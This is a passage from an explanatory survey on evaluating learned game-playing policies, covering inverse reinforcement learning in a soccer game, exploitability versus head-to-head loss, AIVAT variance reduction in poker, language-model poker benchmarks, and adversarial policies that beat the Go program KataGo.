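The 2014 algorithm assumed that the game was zero-sum. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) repeated the soccer test without that assumption. The demonstrators still played the zero-sum game at an exchange rate of 0.6, but the new algorithm inferred a separate reward for each player. It assumed only that the demonstrators played an adversarial equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where neither player does worse if the other changes its action. In a zero-sum game, every Nash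 equilibrium is adversarial.

The six priors were much like the earlier ones, except that possession was worth 0.5 in the weak mean instead of 0.8. The researchers simulated 5,000 rounds per setting and reported wins and losses as percentages of all rounds, including undecided ones. The results below are against an opponent who used the true reward.

| Prior | Wins / losses at rate 0.4 | At rate 1 | At rate 0 |
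|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mean, weak covariance | 0 / 32.44 | 0 / 58.00 | 0 / 49.98 |
| Weak mean, strong covariance | 20.40 / 25.46 | 20.50 / 38.24 | 42.88 / 50.16 |
| Medium mean, weak covariance | 4.60 / 30.12 | 9.36 / 44.00 | 10.44 / 49.88 |
| Medium mean, strong covariance | 24.86 / 24.94 | 25.10 / 24.80 | 49.97 / 50.02 |
| Strong mean, weak covariance | 14.90 / 30.52 | 6.80 / 42.50 | 15.42 / 50.08 |
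| Strong mean, strong covariance | 25.26 / 24.80 | 25.00 / 24.80 | 50.14 / 49.86 |

With the strong covariance and a medium or strong mean, the learned policy again matched an opponent who knew the true reward. With the strong covariance and the weak mean, it lost by 5 percentage points at a rate of 0.4 and by 18 at a rate of 1, whereas the zero-sum algorithm had broken even with a similar prior. Without the zero-sum assumption, the algorithm apparently needs a better initial guess.

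The column for a rate of 0 is the easiest to interpret. The opponent wins about 50% of rounds whatever the learned policy does, presumably because it starts with the ball in half of them and neither player can take the ball from the other. The learned policy starts with the ball in the remaining rounds, so its win percentage measures how well it attacks. With the medium mean and weak covariance, it scores in about a fifth of the rounds it starts with the ball.

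Counting all rounds also measures the head-to-head loss better than counting only decisive ones. The weakest prior's policy never wins, so it wins 0% of decisive rounds at every exchange rate. But at a rate of 0.4, two thirds of its rounds are undecided, and its average score is −0.32, compared with −1 over decisive rounds alone. Leaving out undecided rounds can also reverse a ranking. A policy that wins 1% of all rounds and loses 4% wins 20% of its decisive rounds and has an average loss of 0.03. Another that wins 30% and loses 50% wins more of its decisive rounds, 37.5%, but has a larger average loss of 0.20.

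Neither way of counting gives the exact head-to-head loss for this game, because discounting makes an early goal worth more than a late one. A policy that scores slowly may win as often as one that scores quickly but receive less discounted reward.

### Contests between two learned policies

In the same study, Lin and colleagues also played the new algorithm's policies against those of three rival methods. The first was the zero-sum algorithm from 2014. The second, a decentralised method, infers each player's reward separately, assuming that the players follow a Nash equilibrium. The third, a single-agent method, treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Where a method needed a prior, both sides used the same kind. The table shows the new algorithm's wins and losses, as percentages of all rounds, at an exchange rate of 0.4.

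| Prior | Against the zero-sum method | Against the decentralised method | Against the single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mean, weak covariance | 0 / 2.40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak mean, strong covariance | 22.76 / 28.94 | 27.10 / 0 | 25.10 / 0 |
| Medium mean, weak covariance | 0 / 0 | 6.04 / 0 | 5.52 / 0 |
| Medium mean, strong covariance | 24.86 / 25.12 | 25.28 / 0 | 28.50 / 10.12 |
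| Strong mean, weak covariance | 11.24 / 10.60 | 13.98 / 0 | 14.20 / 0 |
| Strong mean, strong covariance | 25.28 / 25.06 | 24.90 / 0 | 25.80 / 0 |

A result of 0/0 means nobody scored in 5,000 rounds. Both rewards led to policies too poor to score even against each other. This happened in 9 of the 54 contests with rival methods across the three exchange rates. Someone who saw only the difference between wins and losses would mistake 0/0 for a perfect draw, the same result two equilibrium policies would get.

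A close result can also mislead when goals are scored, because two evenly matched policies may both be poor. With the strong mean and weak covariance, the new algorithm won 11.24% of rounds against the zero-sum method and lost 10.60%, but against the true-reward opponent its policy lost twice as often as it won. At an exchange rate of 1, the new algorithm with the medium mean and weak covariance beat the zero-sum method by 9.20% to 5.60% but lost to the true-reward opponent by 44.00% to 9.36%.

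Lopsided wins are just as hard to interpret. The decentralised method's policy never scored in any of the 18 settings, so any opponent that scored at all would have won every decisive round against it.

An earlier contest had the same problem. In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) played the zero-sum method against a single-agent method, using the strong covariance throughout. They simulated 5,000 rounds at each of three exchange rates, and neither player knew the true reward. With the weak and strong means, the zero-sum method won 100% of the decisive rounds at every rate. With the medium mean, it won 77.13% at a rate of 0, 63.23% at 0.6 and 62.30% at 1.

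The differences between these figures probably come from the single-agent policy, rather than from the medium mean giving the zero-sum method a worse reward. Against a true-reward opponent, the zero-sum method reached about 50% with each of the three means under the strong covariance. In the later study, the single-agent method scored only when it used the medium mean with the strong covariance. The win rate of 100% therefore shows mainly that the single-agent policy could not score.

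These contests support a ranking of the methods in this game. The new algorithm clearly did better than the decentralised and single-agent methods, and in most settings it did about as well as the zero-sum method while assuming less. But a ranking doesn't show how far even the best method is from equilibrium play, so the evaluator needs a reference policy to find that out.

### Why the researchers preferred play to reward error

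In the soccer part of the 2018 study, Lin and colleagues did not report any distance between the inferred and true rewards. They had concluded from the earlier experiment that rewards further from the true one tend to produce worse play, but that distance is not an accurate measure of a reward's quality. In that experiment, for example, at an exchange rate of 0, rewards with shot-probability distances of 0.2058 and 0.0259 led to nearly the same win rate, while rewards with distances of 0.2058 and 0.2169 led to win rates 13 percentage points apart.

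Another experiment in the 2018 study is a clearer case, with the two measures ranking methods in opposite orders. Two players cross a small grid to their homes and cooperate to maximize their combined score. The researchers inferred one player's reward, derived a policy from it and paired this policy with the other original player. They then measured how far the pair's combined score fell short of the best possible one, averaging the squared shortfall over all starting states. This is the cooperative counterpart of a head-to-head test.

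In the version of the game where each player has a separate home, the single-agent method had a smaller reward error than the decentralised method (0.061 against 0.104), but its policy did worse with the original partner, with a squared shortfall of 0.223 against 0.197. Choosing between the two by reward error alone would therefore have meant picking the worse partner. In the version where the players share a home, the single-agent method had both the smaller reward error (0.060 against 0.106) and the smaller shortfall (0.179 against 0.202). The researchers' own method had the smallest reward error and shortfall in both versions.

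## What a result against an equilibrium player can show

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, "always rock", the 40–30–30 policy and the equilibrium policy all draw on average with an equilibrium reference, so no number of rounds against it will distinguish them. The same problem arises in every game whose equilibrium involves mixing, because every action in a player's equilibrium mix does equally well against an equilibrium opponent.

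### Why flawed policies can draw

Suppose player 2 uses an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game. Let v*(s) be the value of the game from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be player 1's expected score after choosing action a in s, if both players follow the equilibrium from the next step on. No action can have a Q*(s,a) above v*(s), because player 1 would then gain by switching to it. The actions that player 1's equilibrium policy uses have an average Q*(s,a) of v*(s), so each of them must have a Q*(s,a) of exactly v*(s). Player 1 can therefore mix these actions in any proportions, in every state, and its expected score will still equal the game value.

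The head-to-head loss of any learned policy follows from the same quantities:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(v^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where a_t is the learned policy's action at step t of a game against the reference. Each bracket is the cost of one action. To check the formula, write Q* as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected v* at the next state. Every later v* then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves v*(s) minus the learned policy's expected score.

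No bracket is negative, so good actions can't make up for bad ones. A clear loss proves that the policy sometimes chooses actions that lower its expected payoff even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit it. Examples are throwing rock in the game with the well and never shooting in the soccer game. An opponent who did try to exploit the policy would win at least as much.

A loss of zero proves much less. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, distinguish expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium players never use and that loses something against them. A frequency mistake is choosing an action from the equilibrium mix too often or too rarely, which loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, only frequency mistakes are possible.

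The formula also gives no weight to states that never occur in play against the reference policy. If a reference policy for poker never bets ten times the pot, playing against it doesn't test how the learned policy would respond to such a bet.

### Three policies that draw with the equilibrium

Kuhn poker is a small game in which both sides' policies are easy to write down. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A player can bet one more chip, and the other either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Poker players can't see the whole state, but the argument still holds if each complete plan for a hand counts as a single action.

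*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how several simple policies fare in this game. Its "nit" bets and calls only with a king, while its "maniac" also bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen. In the paper's reference equilibrium, players bluff with a jack a third of the time, and call with a queen one third or two thirds of the time, depending on who acts first. The nit and the maniac are opposite extremes, but both take only actions that are part of the equilibrium mix. Averaged over both seats, each breaks exactly even against the equilibrium and loses 0.25 chips per hand to a best response.

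A third policy, the "caller", never bluffs but calls with every queen. It too uses only equilibrium actions. The table gives the average result in chips per hand for the policy in each row. The results among the three policies come from working through all six possible deals in both seats.

| | Against nit | Against maniac | Against caller | Against equilibrium | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
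| Nit | 0 | −0.083 | 0.167 | 0 | −0.250 |
| Maniac | 0.083 | 0 | −0.250 | 0 | −0.250 |
| Caller | −0.167 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | −0.167 |

Results between policies need not be transitive. The maniac beats the nit, the nit beats the caller, and the caller beats the maniac, so no single ranking could predict all three results. The policies' results in the equilibrium column don't predict any of the three.

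### What an equilibrium opponent leaves unmeasured

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it often wins little from weak opponents. In Kuhn poker, a player who always passes, and so folds to every bet, loses 0.14 chips per hand to the equilibrium policy and 1 chip per hand to a best response.

Murgoci and colleagues designed an agent, AlphaExploitem, to collect more of this money. Before each decision, a neural network reads a record of every hand the agent has already played against the current opponent. During training, the agent faced strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of old versions, and weak players that the researchers had written by hand, including some that fold too much and some that raise with almost anything.

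The experiment compared AlphaExploitem with an agent trained only against its own strongest past versions, in the style of an earlier system called AlphaHoldem. They played Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Both agents came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy. Against eight weak opponents, AlphaExploitem earned about 1.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets), the other agent about 0.5, and the equilibrium policy itself 0.41. A test against the equilibrium policy alone would have shown almost no difference between the two agents, although AlphaExploitem earned about twice as much from players who make mistakes.

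Much of the difference came from adapting to the opponent. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, AlphaExploitem's earnings fell to 0.54. Against twelve weak opponents it had not faced in training, it earned 1.16 with the record and 0.52 without it. Play against an equilibrium opponent can't reveal this skill, because such an opponent has no habits worth exploiting.

Contests between language models show similar irregularities. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play two-player Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands on average, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 came third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. The ranking and the match records differ partly because the ranking is based on chips and the records on wins,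 and Grok 4 won by large margins when it did win. A model's rank is still a poor guide to how it will do against a particular opponent.

### How many games a test needs

A policy that draws on average will rarely finish a match exactly level. If the true win rate is p and the games are independent, the standard error of the measured rate after n games is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

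At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.25 percentage points for 64 games and 0.5 points for 10,000. A policy exactly as good as its opponent will usually win between 38% and 62% of a 64-game match, even though a true win rate of 38% would mean a serious weakness and 62% a clear advantage. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so measuring the win rate to within one point takes (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.01)², or about 9,600 games. Halving the margin takes four times as many games. Comparing two learned policies that each played the reference separately takes twice as many games per policy for the same margin, because both results contain error.

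The soccer study's 10,000 rounds per setting were thus enough to show that the true win rate was well below 50% when the observed rate was 37.6%, but not enough to show that it was below 50% when the observed rate was 49.2%.

Poker needs far more games, because a few large pots can outweigh thousands of small ones. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports tests in which the standard deviation of a single hand's result was about 13 big blinds. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost and colleagues. At that standard deviation, measuring a win rate to within 5 big blinds per 100 hands would take about 259,000 hands. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin in poker, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

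### Removing luck from the score

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", to get more information from each hand. It adjusts the score for luck without changing the expected score.

The simplest adjustment is for the cards. Suppose a player gets a good or a bad card with equal probability, and wins 6 chips with the good one and loses 4 with the bad one. The average result is 1, and each result is 5 away from it. Before seeing any results, the evaluator guesses that the good card is worth 3 chips and the bad card −3, so the guesses average 0. The evaluator then subtracts 3 from the result after a good card and adds 3 after a bad one. The adjusted results, 3 and −1, still average 1, but each is now 2 away from the average.

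Poor guesses make the score noisier without biasing it. If the evaluator had the guesses backwards, the adjusted results would be 9 and −7, which also average 1 but are each 8 away from it.

The same adjustment works for a player's own random choices if the evaluator knows the probabilities. A player who bluffs 30% of the time and happens to bluff at the right moment has been lucky, just like a player who draws a good card. AIVAT therefore adds one correction for each card dealt and for each decision by a player whose policy the evaluator knows:

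$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{base value}+\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{a}p_h(a)\,u_h(a)-u_h(a_h)\Big).$$

Here h runs over these random events, p_h(a) is the probability of outcome a, a_h is the outcome that occurred, and u_h(a) is the evaluator's guess at what outcome a is worth. Each correction is the probability-weighted average of the guesses minus the guess for the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is Σp_h(a)u_h(a) − Σp_h(a)u_h(a), which is zero whatever the guesses are.

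The base value averages over information that was hidden from the opponent. Suppose "always rock" plays one round against the reference, which throws paper. The other player couldn't see that throw and would have chosen rock regardless, so the evaluator can replace the actual result, −1, with the average over all three possible throws, which is 0. One round then gives the exact answer. In poker, the evaluator averages over all the private hands the known player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. It weights each possible hand by how likely the known player's policy was to make the observed bets with it. The full version of AIVAT also averages each correction over the possible hidden cards.

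Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em in which a program played itself. Adjusting only for the dealt cards reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 21.29, and AIVAT reduced it to 8.10. The number of hands required is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by a factor of about ten, from 259,000 to 25,000 in the earlier calculation. Better guesses reduce the standard deviation further. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the reduction was even larger in the evaluation of DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

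In Leduc hold'em, where Burch and colleagues could calculate very accurate guesses, AIVAT removed almost all the luck from games between two copies of an equilibrium policy. The standard deviation fell from 3.513 chips to 0.006 when the evaluator knew one player's policy and to 0.004 when the evaluator knew both. When a player who called or raised at random replaced one copy, the guesses no longer suited the game. The standard deviation then fell from 5.76 to only 1.44 when the evaluator knew just the equilibrium player's policy, and to 1.78 when the evaluator knew both. An evaluator testing a learned policy normally knows both policies, but good guesses matter more than knowing the second policy.

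The guarantee against bias holds only if the evaluator fixes the guesses before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played with human professionals and adjusted the guesses afterwards to make the scores as consistent as possible. All fourteen players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other guesses, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won, or that it had lost.

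Stopping a match when the result looks favourable can also produce a false result, because the usual margin of error assumes that the evaluator decided the number of games in advance. In a simulation in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), evaluators who kept checking and stopped at the first favourable result found a difference 61% of the time when there was none. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by using a wider margin of error that remains valid however often the evaluator checks. Combining it with AIVAT makes up for the extra width. Across 15 language-model poker agents, AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. With an approximate confidence sequence, unadjusted scores needed a median of 74 times as many hands to reach the same precision as AIVAT. With a version designed to give an exact guarantee for any number of hands, the saving was only a factor of 1.37.

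### Language models against a near-equilibrium poker player

The GTO Wizard Benchmark, released in March 2026, has an agent play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. Because they alternate seats, the game value is zero, so an agent's average loss approximates its head-to-head loss. AIVAT uses GTO Wizard AI's action probabilities to cut the standard deviation to about a third. It doesn't need the agent's action probabilities, so it suits language models well.

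Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands. The models received a text description of each hand and had no calculators or other tools. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Agent | Chips actually won | Score after AIVAT | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
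| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4 (high reasoning) | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Random actions | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips, but the adjusted scores show that they were lucky. The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. All the models made expected-value mistakes, and some misread their own cards. GPT-5.3, for example, was wrong about whether its cards were of the same suit in about 2% of hands.

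The models also made frequency mistakes that the scores don't capture. GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards appeared only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could have guessed what it held. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it doesn't take advantage of this. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes and consider the models highly exploitable.

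GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker study tools, owns the reference program and runs the tests, so outsiders can play against it but can't inspect its policy. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero but don't give a measured figure. Their main evidence of its strength is that it beat Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Beating one opponent shows that the program is strong, but not how close its policy is to equilibrium. If the policy has weaknesses, an agent could score well by happening to exploit them. The company also updates the program, so scores against different versions may not be comparable.

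Later results on the benchmark are better. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives language models a library of advice written by expert players. At each decision, a fixed set of rules classifies the situation, selects the relevant advice and narrows the options to a few reasonable actions, from which the model chooses. GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand without this help and 57 ± 21 with it, or 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands (margins here are one standard error). Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 204 ± 44 to 80 ± 29. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 170 ± 28 to 87 ± 64, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules without any language model lost 132 ± 19, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own, so the two together did better than either alone.

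The benchmark rewards avoiding expected-value mistakes, and ruling out unreasonable actions is a direct way to avoid them. The scores can't show whether PokerSkill also makes the models harder to exploit. They also don't show that GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill would beat Slumbot, even though Slumbot lost more to GTO Wizard AI. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, none of the language models tested on the benchmark has beaten GTO Wizard AI.

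Grok 4 illustrates how much the choice of opponent matters. In Game Arena it ranked above both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but against GTO Wizard AI it did much worse than either and, within the margin of error, no better than an agent that folds every hand. The conditions differed, since players in Game Arena started with half as many chips and could study their opponent's earlier hands. But Grok 4 ranked high there because it won large amounts in a few favourable pairings, such as with GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches, and a near-equilibrium opponent doesn't give it the chance to make such easy profits.

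## Finding the opponent that beats the policy

An equilibrium opponent doesn't punish predictable play, so a policy can draw with it and still have serious weaknesses. To find them, the evaluator looks for the opponent that does best against this particular policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a learned policy in player 1's seat is

$$E(s)=v^{*}(s)-\min_{\pi^{2}}V^{\hat\pi^{1},\,\pi^{2}}(s).$$

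The minimum is over every policy player 2 could use, and a policy that attains it is a best response. If the exploitability is zero from every state, the learned policy is an equilibrium policy.

In rock-paper-scissors the game value is 0, and the evaluator has to check only the three opponents that always play the same throw, because no mixture of throws can do better than its best throw. The table shows the opponent's average gain per round.

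| Learned policy | Opponent throws rock | Opponent throws paper | Opponent throws scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the players repeat the game forever with γ = 0.9, the first two figures become 10 and 1. So an exploitability figure means little without the reward scale and the discount factor.

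The head-to-head loss can never exceed the exploitability, because exploitability is based on the learned policy's lowest score against any opponent, and the reference policy is one of those opponents. In the game with the well, 40–30–30 has a head-to-head loss of 0.13, but an opponent who always throws the well gains 0.4 per round. In the same game, "always rock" has a head-to-head loss of 0.33 and an exploitability of 1.

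### Several policies at once

Outside zero-sum games, there is no single game value to compare with. The evaluator instead takes a set of policies π, one per player, and calculates how much each player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\delta_i=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}.$$

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) calls the largest of these gains the Nash gap. Many researchers instead report the sum of the gains, called NashConv. Both measures are zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

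Suppose player 1 always throws rock and player 2 plays 40–30–30. They draw on average. Player 1 could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, and player 2 could gain 1 by doing the same. The Nash gap is 1 and NashConv is 1.1. Some researchers divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, which is 0.55 here.

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals the sum of the two policies' separate exploitabilities. However, the amount one player could gain by switching policies can be a misleading measure of how exploitable that player's current policy is. If player 1 always throws rock and player 2 always throws paper, player 1 could gain 2 by switching to scissors, while player 2 could gain nothing. The two policies are equally exploitable, but player 2 has nothing to gain because paper is already the best throw against rock.

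A Nash gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If the two people walking towards each other choose sides at random, each scores 0.5 and neither can gain by changing alone, although both would score 1 if they agreed on a side. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr separately measure the value gap, which is how far the players' scores fall short of the demonstrators'. If the demonstrators always step left, the random pair has a value gap of 0.5.

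### Computing a best response

Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium. Once the evaluator fixes the learned policy, player 1 becomes part of the environment, like a die that falls with known probabilities. Player 2 then faces a single-player problem:

$$W(s)=\min_{a^2}\sum_{a^1}\hat\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\Big[r(s,a^1,a^2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,W(s')\Big].$$

W is the learned policy's score against a best response. As in Shapley's iteration, the evaluator can start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the values converge, but each state requires only a minimum over player 2's actions rather than the solution of a matrix game.

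In Raghavan's two-action example, player 1 receives 3 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B until the players first differ. With γ = 0.5, the game's value is 1.070. Suppose player 1's learned policy chooses A half the time, and let W be its expected score against the opponent that holds it to the lowest score. Player 1 expects 0.5 × (3 + 0.5W) if player 2 chooses A and 0.5 × (1 + 0.5W) if player 2 chooses B, so player 2 always chooses B. Starting from W = 0, the iteration gives 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, and approaches 0.667. The exploitability is 1.070 − 0.667, or about 0.40. Against the equilibrium policy, the learned policy would score 1.070, so its head-to-head loss is zero.

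The evaluator can use NashConv to judge a pair of policies in a zero-sum game without knowing the game value or an equilibrium. NashConv is the best score player 1 could get against player 2's policy, minus the score player 1's policy would get against player 2's best response. Computing it requires only these two best responses.

An exact calculation remains practical in fairly large games. In the chasing game on the 5 × 5 grid, one sweep covers about 244 million combinations of state and joint action, which an ordinary computer can handle. Poker is harder for its size because player 2 can't see player 1's cards. Player 2 must take the same action in all situations that look alike, so calculating the best response means weighting each situation by how likely the learned policy was to reach it. This requires going through the entire game tree, according to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers,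 Lockhart and colleagues, 2020). Go has no hidden cards, but it has about 10¹⁷² possible states, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

### Training an opponent

When the game is too large, the evaluator can freeze the learned policy and train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. Suppose training against 40–30–30 produces an opponent that throws paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. This opponent gains 0.025 per round, a quarter of the true exploitability. If training had instead produced an opponent that always throws rock, it would gain nothing, and the evaluator might conclude that the policy has no weakness.

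Chance can also push the estimate above the true figure. If the evaluator saves twenty versions of the opponent during training and reports the highest score, luck probably raised that score. The evaluator should pick the version first and then measure it in new games.

Local best response, which Lisý and Bowling developed for poker, needs no training. The opponent knows the learned policy, so it can work out from the betting how likely each hidden hand is. It then chooses the action that would earn most if nobody bet again during the hand. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the opponent's hand can't win at showdown. If the learned policy folds to a 10-chip bet 60% of the time, a bluff earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 chips on average, and giving up earns 0. The method quickly detects that a policy folds too often. It can miss weaknesses that take several bets to exploit, because it doesn't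 plan its later bets.

Timbers and colleagues generalised this approach by learning the best response with a combination of search and reinforcement learning. They first tried it on small games, where they could calculate the exact exploitability, and their estimates converged to the exact values. Any search for weaknesses can usefully be checked this way, although success in a small game doesn't guarantee success in a large one. They then trained an opponent against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without looking ahead and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move.

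Training a new opponent for every policy takes a lot of computation. *ApproxED* (2023) instead learns a function that takes the current policies as input and returns an approximate best response for each player. It uses these responses to estimate exploitability, then adjusts the policies to reduce it. A policy with low estimated exploitability may have learned to avoid only the weaknesses that the function can find, so a final evaluation should use a separately trained opponent.

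MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches, without training an opponent, for situations where the policy plays badly, and keeps a varied collection of the worst. This is faster than training an opponent and can reveal several kinds of mistake, but a mistake adds to exploitability from the normal start of the game only if an opponent can bring about the situation where it occurs.

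### The attack on KataGo

The best-known attempt to find such an opponent targeted KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues began their work. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a "visit", and more visits per move usually mean stronger play.

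The opponents, called adversaries, trained against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't read its weights. It used that network to predict KataGo's replies during its search, and it learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. A new adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so training started with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when the adversary won often enough.

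The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It had trained for 20.4 days on a single graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of KataGo's training. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

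The second adversary trained against the repaired version for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
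|---|---|---|
| No search, with passing repair | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with passing repair | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at ten million visits has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the adversary clearly wins more often than it loses. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, the game value is 0.5. A win rate of 97.3% therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

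The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ranking opponents by general strength would not have led anyone to pick it. Wang and colleagues know of no earlier use of the weakness, although many players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. In ordinary play, the human needs the extra stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

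### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network playing at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network playing at 4,096 visits.

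Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later official networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. The table shows how new adversaries fared when the programs searched deeply. The December 2023 result comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary.

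| Program | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Official KataGo network, December 2023 | 27% |
| Official KataGo network, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

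The nine rounds also show how easily an evaluator can underestimate exploitability. Three intermediate versions of KataGo lost few games to the adversaries trained against them. The final adversary beat all three, even when they searched deeply, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. They also trained a separate adversary against the final KataGo version, which won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. An evaluator who used only that adversary might have concluded that deeper search solved the problem, but the ninth adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits.

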